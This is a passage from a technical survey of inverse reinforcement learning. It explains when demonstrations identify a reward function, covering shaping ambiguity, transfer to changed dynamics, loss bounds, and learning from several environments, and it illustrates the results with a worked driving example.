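for every action in every state that the demonstrator can reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in 2026 that shaping terms and changes in never-visited situations are the only changes that leave the demonstrator's behaviour as it was, and they extend this to continuous states and actions. The unknown collision weight in the braking example is of the never-visited kind. The previous section showed that every flat direction is unidentified. For this demonstrator the converse holds as well.

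In the grass-and-water example, the direction (1, −1) did not change the value of any policy. To check this direction against the condition, we can treat the roadside, grass and water as states that the car passes through before the trip ends, and where it collects the reward. The direction then adds 1 to the reward on grass and subtracts 1 in water. Let Φ be −1 on grass, 1 in water and 0 elsewhere.

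| State and action | Reward added by (1, −1) | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| Start, road | 0 | 0 |
| Start, shortcut | 0 | γ(0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1) = 0 |
| On grass | 1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| In water | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The columns agree, so the direction is unidentified. Only the second row involves the odds of grass and water, and the columns match in that row only because the odds are equal. If the shortcut becomes all grass, the shaping term there is −γ while the added reward is still 0, and no other choice of Φ restores the match. The direction (1, 1) fails the test even with equal odds, because it needs Φ to be −1 on both grass and water, which again gives −γ in the second row. The demonstrations therefore did reveal the sum of the two weights.

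Using few features can remove the ambiguity. With 20 states and 5 actions, the shaping terms span 20 dimensions of a 100-dimensional space, and k independent features span k dimensions. If the features pointed in random directions, the two subspaces would normally share only the zero vector as long as k was at most 80, and a learner could then recover all the weights from one environment. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same general point that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. In a particular problem, the demonstrations determine the weights if the matrix whose columns are the features and the shaping terms has rank k plus the number of states, assuming that the demonstrator can reach every state.

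At the other extreme, a separate feature for every state-action pair lets the learner represent all 20 shaping directions, so they all stay unknown. One feature per state is an intermediate case. These features always sum to 1, so raising every weight equally adds a constant to the reward. Demonstrations cannot identify this constant, but it does no harm. Whether any harmful directions remain depends on the dynamics.

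Real features are not random, however, and a short list does not guarantee that the weights can be identified. Grass and water are only two features, and one combination of them is still unidentified. A short list also helps only by assuming that it includes everything important to the demonstrator. If that assumption is false, the condition may still single out one set of weights, but they will be wrong.

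Not knowing λ is less serious. If the learner assumes twice the true value, the formula for f fits the same policy with a reward twice as large. When the features otherwise identify the weights, the learner gets the right trade-offs at the wrong scale, and a planner that maximises reward alone makes the same choices at any scale.

### A demonstrator who always takes the best action

All of this relies on a demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that identification up to shaping follows from the entropy bonus. It generally fails with other bonuses, such as one that lets the demonstrator avoid poor actions completely, and when the demonstrator must also obey safety constraints.

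For a strict optimiser, Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which rewards remain possible. In the notation used here, they are all the rewards of the form

f(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − c(s, a),

where v is again arbitrary. The number c(s, a) is zero if the action is optimal and positive otherwise. This is Cao and colleagues' formula with −c(s, a) in place of λ log π(a | s), but the demonstrations no longer give the size of that term.

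This leaves far more unknown. With 20 states, 5 actions and a single best action in each state, there are 80 unknown positive numbers c and 20 unknown values v. That makes 100 unknowns, as many as in the reward itself, so the demonstrations confine the reward to a region with the same dimension as the full space. In the grass-and-water example, a driver who always takes the road shows only that the two weights have a negative sum. Weights of 10 for grass and −11 for water fit this behaviour, but they give an all-grass shortcut a reward of 10. Cao and colleagues mention an even simpler reward that fits any strict optimiser, which is positive for the action the demonstrator took in each state and zero for every other action. Planning with it reproduces the old policy under all dynamics.

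Demonstrations may determine even less than this description suggests, because Skalse and colleagues assume that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, so an action the learner never sees must be worse. Without that assumption, the all-zero reward is possible again. They also point out that a strict optimiser may visit only a small part of the environment. Rewards elsewhere can then vary widely, as long as they would not have led the demonstrator to go there.

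Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the original environment, because every remaining reward leads to the same optimal actions there. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in every environment except those with one state and two actions, two rewards can have the same optimal policies and rank the other policies differently. If a flood closes the best road, the learner needs to know which road is second best, and a demonstrator who always takes the best road may never have shown it.

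### Rewards that depend on the next state

Learning a reward R(s, a, s′) for whole transitions makes shaping harmless but introduces another ambiguity. The value of an action depends only on its average reward over the possible next states, so a learner can raise the reward for one next state and lower it for another without affecting any policy, as long as the average under the old dynamics stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call such a change S′-redistribution.

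Demonstrations in one environment leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. Suppose we choose any number L(s, a) for each state and action where they differ. Some redistribution of the true reward over next states has exactly L(s, a) as its average under the new dynamics and still fits the demonstrations perfectly. The proof treats the rewards for the possible next states as unknowns in two linear equations. One fixes their average under the old probabilities, and the other sets their average under the new ones to L(s, a). The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

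Suppose the shortcut's odds of grass and water move from 50–50 to 60–40. A reward of 51.2 for landing on grass and −51.8 for landing in water averages −0.3 under the old odds, just like the true reward. Under the new odds it averages 10, while the true reward averages −0.2. If the odds had moved only to 51–49, a reward of 514.7 for grass and −515.3 for water would also have averaged −0.3 before the change and 10 after it.

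Small changes in the dynamics seem to do this much damage only when rewards are very large. If the learner keeps every reward between −1 and 1, the learned average after the shift to 60–40 must lie between −0.44 and −0.16. That range is still wide enough to mislead a planner when the alternatives are close. Skalse and Abate do not limit the size of rewards. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Whatever the true reward is, the rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well lie at distances of up to 1, even if the new dynamics differ only slightly and in a single state.

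Both results require that rewards be allowed to depend arbitrarily on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and action. The theorem then does not apply, and only the shaping terms in Cao and colleagues' formula remain undetermined. A fixed list of features φ(s, a) rules out redistribution for the same reason.

Features that record where an action leads can reintroduce the ambiguity. If the driver collects the reward on arriving at the grass or the water, the direction (1, −1) is a redistribution. Adding c times this direction to the true weights changes nothing in the original environment but makes an all-grass shortcut worth 0.2 + c, which can be any number. Two features are therefore enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold at that one choice.

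Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor γ, which also appears in the shaping term. If the deployment environment has a different γ, a reward that fits the demonstrations may have the wrong optimal policies there. The only exceptions are environments where the agent's actions don't affect the next state.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The main proposal for avoiding these problems is to learn a reward that depends only on the current state. Fu and colleagues support it with two theorems. The first assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics satisfy a linking condition. Under these assumptions, if a learner finds a state-only reward that reproduces the policy of an entropy-regularised demonstrator, that reward equals the true one up to a constant and so transfers to all dynamics. The second theorem is a converse, which states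 that a reward must be state-only if it gives the right policy under all dynamics. They prove it with their three-state example, in which the shaped reward that failed depended on the action.

Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state. If state A is linked to state B and B is linked to state C, then A is also linked to C. The linking condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

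Suppose that the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term. Both rewards depend only on the state, so the term must be the same for every action, and so must the average of Φ(s′). If transitions are deterministic, all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step must then have the same Φ. The links extend this equality to every state, so Φ is constant and the shaping term adds only a constant to the reward.

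The three-state example fails the condition, because the agent alternates between S and the other two states and nothing links S to them. Cao and colleagues show what can go wrong in such cases. The learner can add c to the reward in S and subtract c/γ in A and B without affecting any decision, even after the two actions swap. But if a new environment let the agent wait in S, a large enough c would make waiting optimal under the learned reward.

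The argument has a gap when transitions are random, because equal averages of Φ(s′) do not imply that Φ is equal at every possible next state. Cao and colleagues also note that Fu and colleagues do not state precisely what the actions must be able to do, and that on some readings the condition is too weak. Their extreme example is an environment with only one action, where the states may all be linked but the demonstrator never makes a choice, so watching it reveals nothing.

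Their own condition compares actions directly. Fix one action a₀ and look for functions v that satisfy

Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′) = 0

for every state s and every action a. Constant functions always do. The demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if there are no others. This is a question about the rank of a matrix, so a computer can check it before anyone collects a demonstration. Cao and colleagues also show when the simpler linking condition is enough. Either the transitions must be deterministic, or each state must offer as many independent probability distributions over next states as there are possible next states.

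The grass-and-water example shows that the two conditions differ. As a single trip, it trivially fails the linking condition because no state leads back to the start. Suppose instead that after each trip, the car is equally likely to stay where it is for another step or return to the start, whatever the driver does. From the start, the car can reach the roadside, the grass and the water. From the roadside, it can stay there or return to the start. All four states are therefore linked, so the modified example meets the linking condition.

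It fails Cao and colleagues' condition. The driver's choice matters only at the start, which gives a single equation:

0.5 v(grass) + 0.5 v(water) = v(roadside).

One solution is v = 1 on grass, −1 in water and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the corresponding change adds 0.55 to the reward on grass and subtracts 0.55 in water, which is the same direction (1, −1) as before, scaled by 0.55. A learner that relied on the linking condition would trust its reward under all dynamics, even though the demonstrations gave no information about the reward on grass relative to water. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state does not help here, because the true reward already does.

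Other choices within the same environment could settle the question. If the driver could decide whether to stay or leave after each trip, how often they stayed on grass and in water would reveal the value of each, and the example would pass both tests. A second shortcut with 60–40 odds would also separate the two weights. The learner needs the demonstrator's choices, and not just chance, to change the balance between grass and water.

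Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found the linking condition too weak. In their three-state counterexample, the middle state leads to all three states with equal probability and the outer two lead only to themselves. They propose a different test, which averages the transition probabilities over the demonstrator's actions to get a matrix P and requires P minus the identity matrix to have rank one less than the number of states.

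This test does not close the gap, because averaging over actions discards the differences between them that make a choice informative. Cao and colleagues' one-action environment passes whenever the agent can get from every state to every other, although nothing can be learned from its demonstrations. The repeated grass-and-water trips pass for the same reason. Of the three conditions, only Cao and colleagues' gives the right answer in both cases.

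Even that condition presupposes that the true reward depends only on the state. A driver who dislikes hard braking for its own sake does not satisfy this unless the state records how hard the car is braking. The learner can partly check the assumption from the demonstrations. Cao and colleagues prove that some state-only reward explains a policy exactly when a function v satisfies

λ log[π(a | s)/π(a₀ | s)] = γ Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′)

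for every state and action. With 20 states and 5 actions this amounts to 80 equations in 20 unknowns, so a demonstrator who cares about actions will usually violate some of them. If no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest taking the v that comes closest in the least-squares sense, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. But the check is weakest where the choices are least informative. In the repeated grass-and-water trips, the choice at the start supplies one equation for four unknowns, and some state-only reward will fit however often the driver takes the shortcut.

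## Theory: how large the loss can be after a change

If rewards can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny change to the dynamics can ruin a learned reward. If rewards are bounded, the loss shrinks as the two environments become more alike, and several proofs give upper bounds on it. Some methods try to reduce the loss without new demonstrations. A few use extra knowledge about the reward, while the rest only choose a policy that does tolerably well whichever reward is true.

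### Copying the demonstrator's accidents

Viano and colleagues analyse re-matching with one feature per state. The learner tries to match the discounted share of time the demonstrator spent in each state, and if several policies do this, it picks the most random one. The reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrator is strictly optimal. The learner knows its own environment's dynamics but not the demonstrator's.

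They measure the change in dynamics by the L1 distance

d = max_{s, a} Σ_s′ |T(s′ | s, a) − T′(s′ | s, a)|,

which adds up the changes in probability for each action in each state and takes the largest total. If a shortcut's odds of grass and water move from 50–50 to 60–40, the distance is 0.2. The largest possible value is 2. If no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and an exact match exists, then

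loss ≤ γ R_max d/(1 − γ)².

A learner with an exact match earns what the demonstrator earned, so its loss is the best value under the new dynamics minus the best value under the old ones. Let Δ be the largest difference between these two best values from any state. Over one step, the change in transition probabilities alters the expected future value by at most d R_max/(1 − γ), and the difference in value at the next state adds at most Δ. Both effects are discounted by γ, so Δ ≤ γ(Δ + d R_max/(1 − γ)), and solving for Δ gives the bound.

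Viano and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice between two actions. The first leads to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the second to a bad state, which gives −1. In the demonstration environment, the first action fails with probability 0.1 and leads to the bad state, so the demonstrator ends up there a tenth of the time despite always taking the first action. In the learner's environment, the first action never fails, but the learner matches the demonstrator's totals by taking the second action a tenth of the time. With γ = 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of the 9 it would earn by always taking the first action.

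They call the bound tight because the loss in this example grows in proportion to d, as the bound does, but the loss is 1.8 and the bound is 18. The loss comes much closer to the bound in a small variant of the example. The agent starts in the good state and can try to stay there or leave for the bad one. Under the old dynamics, an agent trying to stay has a 1% chance of slipping into the bad state at every step. A learner that copies the slips earns about 8.35 instead of 10, a loss of 1.65 against a bound of 1.8. As the slips become rarer, the ratio of the loss to the bound approaches 1, so no smaller bound of this form could hold in general.

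The bound is useful only for small changes. The values of two policies can differ by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ), and the bound exceeds this limit once d is above 0.22 for γ = 0.9, or 0.02 for γ = 0.99. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, Viano and colleagues add a term that grows with the square root of d and with 1/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9, four actions and rewards between −1 and 1, that term alone is about 290 at d = 0.01, while the limit is 20.

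The requirement of an exact match also matters. Viano and colleagues give a condition for one to exist, but the condition can hold when no policy matches. It treats the learner's action probabilities as unknowns in a set of linear equations and compares the ranks of two matrices, without requiring the probabilities to be non-negative. Suppose the first action in their example fails only in the learner's environment, again with probability 0.1. The condition then holds, but the solution gives the first action probability 1.11 and the second −0.11, so no policy matches. This failure is harmless, because the learner gets closest to the demonstrator by always taking the first action, which is optimal. Re-matching is riskier when the demonstrations come from the noisier environment, because the learner then also tries to match the results of the demonstrator's accidents.

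### Training against an opponent

Their remedy is to attribute some of the demonstrator's bad outcomes to the environment. During training, an opponent takes control with probability 1 − α at each step and makes the worst available move. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights, given that the opponent will interfere.
2. Compute how often the learner and the opponent together visit each state.
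3. Raise the weights of states they visit less than the demonstrator did, and lower the weights of states they visit more.

After training, the learner acts alone. In the example with two actions, an opponent that intervenes 10% of the time accounts for all of the demonstrator's visits to the bad state, so the learner can always choose the good state and lose nothing. If the opponent intervenes 5% of the time, the loss is 0.95, about half of what it was.

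The opponent represents every change in dynamics up to an L1 distance of 2(1 − α), so the natural choice for 1 − α is half the distance between the environments. The general guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary re-matching because it adds 2(1 − α) to γd inside the bound. With the natural choice of α, this more than doubles the bound. The argument for using the method therefore depends on the example and on experiments.

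Viano and colleagues tested it in four grid worlds and in a fifth world where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. The agent moves one cell at a time, but with some probability it lands in a random cell instead. This probability ranged from 0 to 0.2 for the demonstrator and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner. Even a difference of 0.05 between the two was far outside the range where the theorem is informative, because γ was 0.99 in the grid worlds.

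With the learner's noise at 0.05, ordinary re-matching got steadily worse as soon as the demonstrator's noise rose above 0.05. An opponent that acted 5% of the time delayed the decline until the demonstrator's noise passed 0.10, and one that acted 10% of the time delayed it until the noise passed 0.15. When the mismatch was small, the stronger opponent gave worse results than the weaker one. Demonstrations from a less noisy environment did little harm even without an opponent, as the two-action example would suggest. The robust method also did better with only three features, and in a continuous world where noise pushed the agent towards a low-reward area.

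The main comparisons used whichever of four values of α performed best. In practice, someone would have to estimate the demonstrator's dynamics to choose α. That estimate is the only new information the method uses, and it concerns the size of the change and adds nothing about what the demonstrator values.

### Principal angles and small changes

Viano and colleagues also bound the loss from re-planning. The bound falls to zero as the two environments become identical but grows with the size of the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use the angles between the old and new shaping directions to show the role of the unknown part of the reward more explicitly.

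Suppose a reward has two components, so that every reward is a point in the plane, and each environment has a single shaping direction. The demonstrations show that the true reward lies on a certain line, but not where on it. In the new environment, harmless errors run along another line, at an angle θ to the first. If the learner picks a point on the first line at a distance D from the true reward, only the part of this error perpendicular to the second line affects behaviour, and its length is D sin θ. With D = 2, that length is 0.17 for an angle of 5 degrees and 2 for a right angle.

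Real shaping subspaces have one dimension per state, so describing how two of them differ takes several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later one is defined the same way, but using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen. Two environments with 20 states therefore have 20 principal angles. The first is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy in either environment.

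The local transfer theorem applies to an entropy-regularised demonstrator in an environment where every policy visits every state. It states that

loss ≤ (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin² θ_max}.

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. The number ε̂ is the demonstrator's loss in the demonstration environment when scored by the learned reward, and it falls as the learner fits the demonstrations better. The constants η and σ depend on the problem. In the proof, the learned reward lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of the line of rewards that fit perfectly, and the turn between the environments adds at most D sin θ_max to that distance. The loss is at most the square of the total distance, divided by 2η.

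The square appears because an entropy-regularised agent adjusts its behaviour gradually. For example, when λ = 1 and the better of two actions is truly worth 1 more than the other, an agent that overestimates this margin by 0.2 loses about 0.0037, and one that overestimates it by 0.1 loses about a quarter as much. These losses include the bonus for randomness. A strict optimiser would lose nothing from either error, but it could lose a lot if a small error reversed the order of two actions.

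If the two environments have similar enough dynamics, the angles must be small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that sin θ_max is at most γ/(1 − γ) · √(|S|/|A|) times the spectral norm of the difference between the two transition matrices, which is the most that this difference can stretch a unit vector. With 20 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 18, so the bound is informative only if the norm is below about 0.056. One can also compute the angles directly from the two sets of transition probabilities before deploying a policy.

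Applying the theorem doesn't require knowing where on the line the true reward lies, because the position hardly matters near the old dynamics. It does require a limit on D, since without one an error along the line could be large enough to cause harm at any angle above zero. The first term can also be a problem, because with the usual entropy bonus the available lower limit on σ shrinks exponentially as 1/(1 − γ) grows. The learner may then have to fit the demonstrator very closely before the theorem guarantees anything useful. A large angle doesn't prove that transfer will fail, since the learned reward may happen to be close to the true one.

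### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

The analysis so far assumes that the learner knows the dynamics it will face. Hao and colleagues consider a learner that must estimate both sets of dynamics from data. Besides the demonstrations, it has records of states, actions and next states from the deployment environment. These records may come from any policy and do not include rewards.

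The obvious plug-in method estimates the reward from the demonstrations, then uses that estimate to plan in the deployment environment. Each stage solves an equation for a value function, and with limited data and computing time the learner solves the first one imperfectly. Let b₁ be the error left over in the equation for the demonstration environment and b₂ the error in the one for deployment. The plug-in method drives b₂ towards zero while treating the estimated reward as correct, so b₁ directly affects the new policy's values. Hao and colleagues solve both equations jointly. Near the solution, this effectively drives b₂ + C b₁ towards zero, where C describes how an error in the first equation distorts the reward in the second. The correction cancels the direct effect of b₁ and leaves only second-order effects, which shrink much faster as the errors get smaller.

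Both methods still have two other errors, which come from estimating the two sets of transition probabilities from limited data. Only more data can reduce them.

Neither method resolves the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues remove it beforehand with an anchor, which fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. For example, a doctor might specify the reward for giving no treatment in every state. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as the demonstrations leave undetermined. If these numbers are wrong, the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term, however much data the learner has. In the grass-and-water example, the driver has no choice after landing on grass or in water, so the anchor would have to specify directly what each is worth.

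The error bounds also require coverage, meaning that the deployment records must include the situations that the best new policy would visit. For the joint method, the demonstrations must include them too. The dry-road demonstrations do not meet this requirement because they contain no collisions, and an entropy-regularised driver on ice would sometimes brake late and collide.

Hao and colleagues compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They changed the clinical dynamics, the discount factor and the degree of randomness between the two environments, and used "no treatment" as the anchor. The learner had 25,000 simulated episodes from the deployment environment but as few as 2,500 demonstrations. The table gives the results for 2,500 demonstrations, averaged over 10 datasets with 10 training runs each.

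| λ in deployment | Squared error in state values: plug-in | Squared error in state values: joint | Loss: plug-in | Loss: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.4 | 6.7 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8 | 6.3 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint method cut the error in the estimated values by 87% to 92%, but cut the loss by only 1% to 4%. A policy chooses by comparing the actions in a state, so overestimating every action's value by the same amount doesn't change its choice. The two methods chose similar treatments, and the plug-in method's errors were mostly in its estimates of how well those treatments would work. Better value estimates would still help a hospital predict a policy's results before using it.

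### Choosing among the rewards that fit

When there is no anchor and no new demonstration, the learner still has to act on some reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares three ways to choose. The learner can take any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. It can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit. Or it can minimise the average loss over those rewards.

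The policy with the smallest average loss is easy to characterise. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, it is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss is generally hard to compute. Both approaches need a limit on the size of the rewards, and the limit affects which policy they choose. Lazzati and Metelli show that if every reward between −1 and 1 counts equally, some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others, so the average favours them before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They instead limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, where an advantage is the gap between an action's value and the value of the state where it is taken. With suitable limits, every policy they consider is optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

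For a strict optimiser, the centroid then assigns 1 to the demonstrator's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, it is log π(a | s), up to scale. Both appeared earlier as rewards that fit the demonstrations perfectly and reproduce the old policy under any dynamics. Averaging over all rewards consistent with the demonstrations therefore comes close to reusing the old policy.

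However, it isn't quite the same. If the demonstrator never visited some states, the first centroid is neutral there, and the planner may return to states the demonstrator did visit. The second centroid reproduces the old policy only if the planner keeps the entropy bonus. Lazzati and Metelli plan without the bonus, so the learner also favors states where the demonstrator was most predictable.

In a test of the method on a 10 × 10 grid, the deployment environment reversed the arrow keys. The demonstrator had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The learner tended to repeat the demonstrated actions in the same cells, even though the right arrow key now moved it left. The centroid does not indicate whether the demonstrator wanted to press that key or to reach the cell where it stopped.

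In the grass-and-water example, an entropy-regularised driver's choices show that the two weights sum to −0.6. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the weight for grass can be anything from −1 to 0.4. The average is −0.3 for both grass and water, which leads to the same losses as the equal weights from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, including the tie when the road floods. The table gives the true loss, excluding any bonus for randomness, from planning with that average and from minimising the worst-case loss.

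| Change | Loss: average reward | Loss: worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut all grass | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Shortcut all water | 0 | 0.23 |
| Road flooded, shortcut all grass | 0 or 1.0 | 0.5 |

When the shortcut is all water, the worst-case learner drives into the water 29% of the time. This policy limits the loss to 0.29 under any weights that fit the demonstrations, whereas always taking the road could lose 0.4, because water might be worth that much. Under the true weights, always taking the road would have lost nothing.

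In the flooded case, the worst-case learner takes each route half the time, which guarantees a loss of at most 0.7. No policy can guarantee a smaller loss, because weights of 0.4 for grass and −1 for water fit the demonstrations exactly as well as the reverse, and the two sets of weights make opposite routes optimal.

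## Theory: when demonstrations from several environments determine the reward

In the grass-and-water example, demonstrations in one environment narrowed the possible weights to the line w₁ + w₂ = −0.6, where w₁ is the weight for grass and w₂ the weight for water. Demonstrations in a second environment give a different line, and only weights on both lines fit both sets of demonstrations. If the lines cross at a single point, that point gives the true weights.

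Suppose the same driver also chooses between the road and a second shortcut, which leads to grass 80% of the time and to water 20% of the time. This shortcut is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 to the driver, the same as the road. An entropy-regularised driver with λ = 1 therefore takes it half the time, compared with 43% for the first shortcut. The log-odds of a shortcut are the logarithm of the probability of taking it divided by the probability of taking the road, and when λ = 1 they equal the difference in value between the two routes. They are −0.3 in the first environment and 0 in the second, so

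0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −0.3  
0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂ = 0.

The second equation gives w₂ = −4w₁. Substituting this into the first gives w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = −0.8, the true weights. A learner that re-plans with these weights still acts optimally if the shortcut becomes all grass or all water, or if the road floods.

This calculation assumes that the driver has the same weights in both environments, the learner knows how the driver turns weights into choices, and both know the dynamics. The other results in this section rest on similar assumptions. Two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so a false assumption can produce wrong weights without warning. If the driver believes that the second shortcut is only 70% grass, its log-odds will be −0.1, and the learner will conclude that grass is worth 0.03 instead of 0.2. Or suppose that the second shortcut is 60% grass and the driver, being new to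 it, chooses twice as randomly there (λ = 2). A learner that assumes λ = 1 throughout will infer weights of 0.7 and −1.3.

### Learners that choose the environments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proposed letting the learner choose the environments. They assume that the demonstrator always acts optimally for a reward that depends only on the state. Every action the demonstrator takes must then be at least as good as the alternatives, which gives a set of linear inequalities on the reward in each environment. Only rewards that satisfy the inequalities from all the environments remain possible.

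No choice of environments reveals the scale of a strict optimiser's rewards or a constant added to all of them. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it harmless, like a change of units. They also assume that the demonstrator does prefer some states to others, since a constant reward fits any behaviour. They call all other ambiguity experimental, and show that a learner who can build any dynamics can remove it with a series of simple choices:

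1. Group the states into pairs, and let the demonstrator either stay in a state or move to its partner. Keep the preferred state of each pair and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise.
3. Raise α for the states where the demonstrator gambles and lower it where the demonstrator stays, halving the range of possible values each time.

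The learner can test all the states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with log(|S|/ε), where ε is the desired accuracy. With 20 states, about ten environments are enough to find the best and worst states. With ten more, the learner can estimate every other state's reward to within 0.001, on a scale where the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1.

In the grass-and-water example, the driver is indifferent between the roadside and a gamble with an 80% chance of grass and a 20% chance of water. The roadside therefore scores 0.8 on a scale from 0 for water, the worst outcome, to 1 for grass, the best. A strict optimiser's choices show the probability at which it switches between the roadside and the gamble, but weights of 2 for grass and −8 for water would give the same probability. The entropy-regularised driver's choices also revealed the size of the weights,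 because the learner knew λ.

Few experimenters can build arbitrary dynamics, so Amin and Singh suggest a greedy rule for a learner with a fixed list of environments. At each step, the learner picks the environment that is sure to rule out the largest volume of rewards, whatever the demonstrator does there. Amin and Singh prove that this rule is nearly as good as the best possible plan, because the volume that an environment rules out can only shrink as the learner observes others. For example, about 23 greedy choices rule out at least 99% of the volume that the best plan could guarantee to rule out with five environments. Computing these volumes exactly is impractical, so Amin and Singh estimate them by sampling rewards and environments.

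Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner change the task as well. Their demonstrator maximises a hidden reward plus a known task reward. When a car parks, for instance, the task reward might be for getting into the space and the hidden reward for courtesy to other drivers. In another example, a strict optimiser can stay on the grass or return to the roadside, and it stays until the learner attaches a penalty of more than 0.2 to grass. The penalty at which it switches measures the hidden reward for grass in the same units. If all the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1 and one state's reward is fixed at zero, ten such tasks determine the rest to within 0.001, however many states there are.

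Changing only the task reward may not be enough. In the 50–50 environment, a bonus for grass or a penalty for water changes the shortcut's value by a known amount, but the unknown part is still half of w₁ + w₂. Amin and colleagues prove that, in any fixed environment, no choice of task rewards can determine the weights along a flat direction. If there are no flat directions, a suitable series of tasks determines the weights. The guaranteed accuracy is worse if the policies' feature expectations vary little in some direction.

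### Learning from corrections

Often the learner cannot choose its tasks at all. For this case, Amin and colleagues have the learner propose a policy for each new task, and the demonstrator shows a better one only if the proposal's loss exceeds ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every set of weights still possible, and plans with the weights at its centre. A correction shows that the true weights lie in a particular half of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the other half and fits a new ellipsoid around what is left. With k weights, this reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(k + 1))) each time. Weights very close to the true ones always survive, so the process must stop. The learner needs at most

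2k(k + 1) ln(4√k/ε)

corrections, if the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of the feature totals add up to at most 1. For two weights and ε = 0.1 this comes to 48 corrections, no matter how many tasks there are or how much their dynamics differ. In the worst case, every method needs a number of corrections that grows at least in proportion to k log(1/ε).

The guarantee holds even if the learner never finds the true weights. If every task is the same, the learner can copy the first correction and never need another, even though most of the ambiguity remains. But the bound limits only the number of mistakes, and any one of them can be serious. A driver who has seen only 50–50 shortcuts may still propose driving into the water when the road first floods, so somebody has to check the proposal before the car moves.

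Amin and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who shows single runs instead of whole policies. The demonstrator has to start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach that state. The upper bound on the number of mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

### When two environments are enough

An entropy-regularised demonstrator reveals more with each choice, so two environments can be enough even if the learner designed neither of them. Cao and colleagues take their formula for the rewards that fit one environment and apply it to both. With subscripts for the two environments, the true reward must satisfy

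f(s, a) = λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)  
f(s, a) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

The learner knows both policies, so setting the two right-hand sides equal leaves only the value functions v₁ and v₂ unknown. This gives one linear equation for each state and action. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations in 40 unknowns. If the learner can solve them for v₁, it can substitute v₁ into the first formula to compute the reward.

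The solution can be unique only up to the usual constant. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if there is no other freedom. More precisely, the equation

u₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) u₁(s′) = u₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) u₂(s′)

must hold for all states and actions only when u₁ and u₂ are constant. Each side has the form of a potential-shaping change in its own environment, so the condition means that only constants count as shaping in both. Demonstrations from such a pair either determine the reward up to a constant or contradict each other. A contradiction means that no single reward explains both policies, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

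*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this condition into a rank test that a computer can run before anyone collects a demonstration. Let T₁(a) be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, with one row for each current state, and let T₂(a) be the same for the second. The test stacks the blocks

[ I − γ₁T₁(a)  I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

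for all the actions into one tall matrix with 2|S| columns, where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The missing 1 is the constant. For 20 states, the required rank is 39.

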